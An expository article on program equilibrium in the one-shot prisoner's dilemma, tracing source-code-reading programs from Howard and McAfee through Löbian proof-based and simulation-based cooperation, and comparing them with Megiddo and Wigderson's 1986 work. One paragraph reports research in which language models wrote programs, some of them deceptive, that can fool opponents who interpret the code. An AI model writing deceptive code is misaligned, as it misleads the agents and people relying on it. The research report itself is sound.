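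The simplest cooperative program compares its opponent's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If player 1 submits anything else, player 2's program defects. Player 1 then gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating, so player 1 cannot gain by switching programs.

Defecting is still the better move against any fixed move by the other player, but here player 2's move depends on player 1's program. Player 1 gets the 5 points for defecting alone only if its program defects while player 2's cooperates. This can't happen, because player 2's program cooperates only with a copy of itself, which also cooperates. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so cooperation is again possible but not guaranteed.

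A program cannot recognize its copies by storing its complete text, because the stored text would have to contain another copy of itself, and so on without end. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, solved this with a 37-line BASIC program that needs to store only half its text. The first 18 lines are instructions, the next 18 repeat them as data, and the last line marks the end. The program goes through its data twice, first to check the opponent's first 18 lines against the stored text, and then to check the next 18 against the same text with the word DATA in front.

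Howard imagined a tournament between five copies of this program and five programs that always defect, with payoffs of 2 each for joint cooperation and 1 each for joint defection. Every program plays each of the other nine once. A defector gets 1 point from every game, for a total of 9, while a matching program gets 2 from each of the four other copies and 1 from each defector, for a total of 13. Howard wanted to clarify Anatol Rapoport's 1966 argument that two fully rational players in the same situation must reach the same decision, so both should cooperate. He replaced the assumption that the players know each other to be rational with the assumption that they know each other's algorithms, an idea he credited to the game theorist Ken Binmore.

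As his paper was going to print, Howard learned that R. P. McAfee had found the same result independently in an unpublished article of 1984. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the matching program through McAfee, Howard, a 1998 book by Rubinstein, and Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), which defined the equilibrium in general terms. Tennenholtz was thinking of software agents acting for different users on a shared computer. He started from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

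Tennenholtz's programming language has a built-in command for comparing programs. This is only a convenience, because programs can reproduce their own code instead, as *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) points out. The language has no loops, so every program stops. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) later allowed general programs and reduced the players' payoffs according to the time their programs took.

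The matching program can support other outcomes besides joint cooperation. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any expected payoffs that players could get by choosing their moves independently, with any probabilities, provided each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1. For example, both players can submit the same program, which defects if the other player's text is different. If the texts match, it cooperates when run for player 1 and cooperates with probability 1/2 when run for player 2. Player 1 then averages 1.5 points and player 2 averages 4. Neither gains by switching, because any other program gets at most 1. Neyman's automata can approach the same averages in a long game, but these programs need only one round.

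### When the texts differ

Howard saw that adding spaces to one line, and changing the stored data to match, would produce a new program that recognizes only its own copies. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of adding a comment to the code. Two players who both want to cooperate but format their programs differently get 1 point each, so they have to agree on the exact text beforehand.

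A program can't avoid this by recognizing every opponent that behaves as it does, because by Rice's theorem no general procedure can tell from their code whether two programs always give the same output. In *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Nakayama instead has programs recognize families, such as an original program and every version made by adding redundant instructions to it. With two such instructions to choose from, ten additions give 2^10 = 1,024 versions, all of which can cooperate with one another.

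Nakayama proves that every family still excludes some program that responds to each opponent exactly as the members do. This outsider therefore cooperates with the members, but they fail to recognize it and defect, so it gets 0 and they get 5.

### Proving that the opponent will cooperate

A program could work out what its opponent will do, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. The obvious method is to run the opponent's program, but if each program starts by running the other, neither finishes. Mihály Bárász and colleagues avoided this in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Their program looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, the program never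 cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

Two copies of this program cooperate with each other, though this is less obvious because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that if a proof system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, then it can prove S itself. Let S be the statement that the two copies cooperate. If S is provable, both copies find the proof and cooperate, which makes S true. The proof system can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S. Both copies therefore find the proof and cooperate.

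Bárász and colleagues put no limit on the length of the proofs, but a real program has to stop searching eventually. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two copies of the program cooperate if the limit is high enough. Critch and colleagues later named the limited program DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It can cooperate with a program whose text differs from its own, but it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 points when defecting would have earned 5.

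CupodBot takes more risk by cooperating unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled what happens when it meets DupocBot. In their proof system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns DupocBot into CupodBot, so the two programs' searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would have proved that DupocBot defects, but DupocBot would cooperate because it had found its own proof. That is impossible in a system that proves only true statements. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

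Duclaux and colleagues also worked out the equilibria of a one-round game with a library of eight programs. Players scored 2 each if both cooperated and 0 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 3 and the other player −1. They found 21 extreme equilibria, the corner points from which the remaining equilibria can be built, in three separate groups. One group gives full cooperation, another gives full defection, and the third is a single equilibrium in which both players cooperate with probability 11/18.

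In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player chooses DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. The only other programs in these equilibria are one that always cooperates and a one-round version of tit-for-tat. A program that always defects gets 3 against the unconditional cooperator and 0 against the other two, so it would earn more than the equilibrium payoff of 2 if the cooperator's probability were above 2/3. Another program in the library gets 2 with the cooperator, 3 by defecting against tit-for-tat, and 0 against DupocBot. It would also earn more than 2 unless DupocBot were at least half as likely as tit-for-tat. If the cooperator has its maximum probability of 2/3, DupocBot must therefore have at least a third of the remaining 1/3, or 1/9.

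Duclaux and colleagues then simulated populations in which programs spread when they score above the average. Two of the match results depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. Under one assumption about that problem, all the populations they sampled from this library reached full cooperation. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9 percent did.

### Simulations that stop

In *Robust program equilibrium* (2019), Oesterheld found a way for programs to simulate each other without running forever. With a small probability ε, Oesterheld's program cooperates without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's play against it and copies the resulting move. When the program plays against a copy of itself, one simulation can start another, but each run has a chance ε of ending the chain. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each program before it copies that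 move, so both real players cooperate. With ε = 0.05, a chain contains 20 runs on average, and fewer than one chain in 100 is longer than 100 runs.

An opponent that cooperates with probability p faces a program that cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. With payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, the opponent's expected score is

1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)p − (1 − ε)p²

For ε = 0.05, the opponent's expected payoff rises from 1.2 points if it always defects to 3 if it always cooperates. For any ε up to 1/3, the payoff keeps rising with p, the opponent's probability of cooperating, so full cooperation is the best reply. Oesterheld's program sometimes cooperates unconditionally, which lets its simulation end but slightly lowers its score against a constant defector. It averages 0.95 points there, while DupocBot gets 1.

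Oesterheld points out that the method resembles tit-for-tat, except that the program copies a simulated move instead of the opponent's move in the previous round. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025), emphasize that programs of this kind respond identically to any two opponents that behave identically. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the programs only run their opponent and never have to decide whether two programs are equivalent.

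Language models can now write the programs for such games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well leading models predict and classify the strategies in a program's code. They also had models submit programs against each other, in pairs and in evolving populations, and tracked how the programs changed over repeated games. Some programs were cooperative, some maximized their own payoff, and some were deceptive. Deceptive code can fool a player that has to interpret it, but not the matching program, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

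### How close the 1986 paper comes

Megiddo and Wigderson's players, like Tennenholtz's, choose programs before the game, and equilibrium means that neither would gain by choosing a different one. The same is true in the work of Neyman and Rubinstein on automata. The 1986 paper is closer to program equilibrium than that work because it uses Turing machines, and an ordinary automaton could not run the matching program. An automaton that reads a text symbol by symbol needs at least one state per symbol to recognize that particular text. But the table describing the automaton has several symbols for each state, so it is always longer than any single text the automaton can recognize. A Turing machine can reconstruct its own description on its tape, much as Howard's program does from its data.

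The 1986 machines, however, have no description of their opponent to compare with their own.

| | Megiddo and Wigderson's game | Program equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| **What a machine receives** | The opponent's past moves | The opponent's source code |
| **Rounds needed for cooperation** | Many | One |
| **What prevents a profitable defection** | No permitted machine can time it | The other program responds to the changed code |
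| **If programs can be any size** | Defection in every round | Cooperation is still possible |

The most important difference is in the last two rows. Suppose two players in a ten-round game submit programs that cooperate throughout if their texts match, and defect throughout if they don't. A player could easily write a program that counts to ten and defects in the last round, but its text would no longer match, so the other program would defect from the first round. The deviating player would get at most 10 points instead of 30.

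Duclaux and colleagues prove a result that shows why machines that cannot read each other's code need repetition to cooperate. If both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the opponent observes, the pure equilibria, in which players do not randomize, have the same outcomes as in the original game. Programs that learn nothing about each other therefore both defect in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Repetition lets a machine observe its opponent's behavior, but only after the opponent has acted.

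Some programs have tried to recognize copies of themselves from moves alone. Howard mentions an entry by J. Graaskamp in Robert Axelrod's tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, which used its opponent's first 56 moves to check whether it was playing a copy of itself. The passwords in Neyman's equilibrium serve a similar purpose. But another program can make the right opening moves and defect later, so Neyman also needs a limit on size. Comparing code requires no such limit, because a program with the same text and the same input cannot behave differently later.

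### What the citations show

The 1986 paper cannot be the origin of the matching program, since McAfee's article is two years older. Howard's 1988 paper credits Axelrod's tournaments for the idea of games between programs and does not cite Megiddo and Wigderson.

Tennenholtz does cite them, but only for the procedural point that a computer can run the players' programs without having the authority to carry out the moves the programs select. When he discusses earlier links between computer science and game theory, he singles out Neyman and Rubinstein's work on memory limits, and he describes his own paper as making "a totally different connection".

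Later surveys also separate the two ideas. Nakayama lists the 1986 paper with work on automata and computational limits, then turns to Howard, who argued "even more drastically" that cooperation is possible in one round. Hubie Chen (2010), in *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium*, discusses Megiddo and Wigderson in the same paragraph as Howard, Tennenholtz and Fortnow, but credits the first two with results on Turing machines with limited states and the other three with results based on self-reference. Neyman's 1998 paper on finite automata also cites the 1986 paper. The 1986 paper's clearest influence is therefore on research into bounded players. It anticipates program equilibrium by treating the choice of a general program as a move in a game, but there is no sign that the idea of reading the opponent's code came from it.

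### Reading code to keep programs small

The two approaches can still be combined. If the machines in the 1986 game could read each other's code, the players could enforce the size limit themselves.

Suppose a game lasts n rounds, where n is a number with a thousand binary digits. Each player submits a machine that counts the states in its opponent's table before the first round. If there are more than 62, it defects throughout, and otherwise it plays grim trigger. An opponent with more than 62 states gets at most 1 point per round. For most values of n, an opponent within the limit cannot gain either, because it cannot time a defection for the last round. Reading the other machine's code doesn't help, because that code is fixed and there is still at most one round in which each machine within the limit can first defect against it.

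Both players therefore cooperate to the end without any outside limit on their machines. The machines don't need identical texts, since any two that follow this rule and pass each other's test will cooperate. But each machine must be small enough to pass its own test. If counting the opponent's states and playing grim trigger takes more than 62 states, the players have to raise the test's limit, and a higher limit protects cooperation only in longer games.
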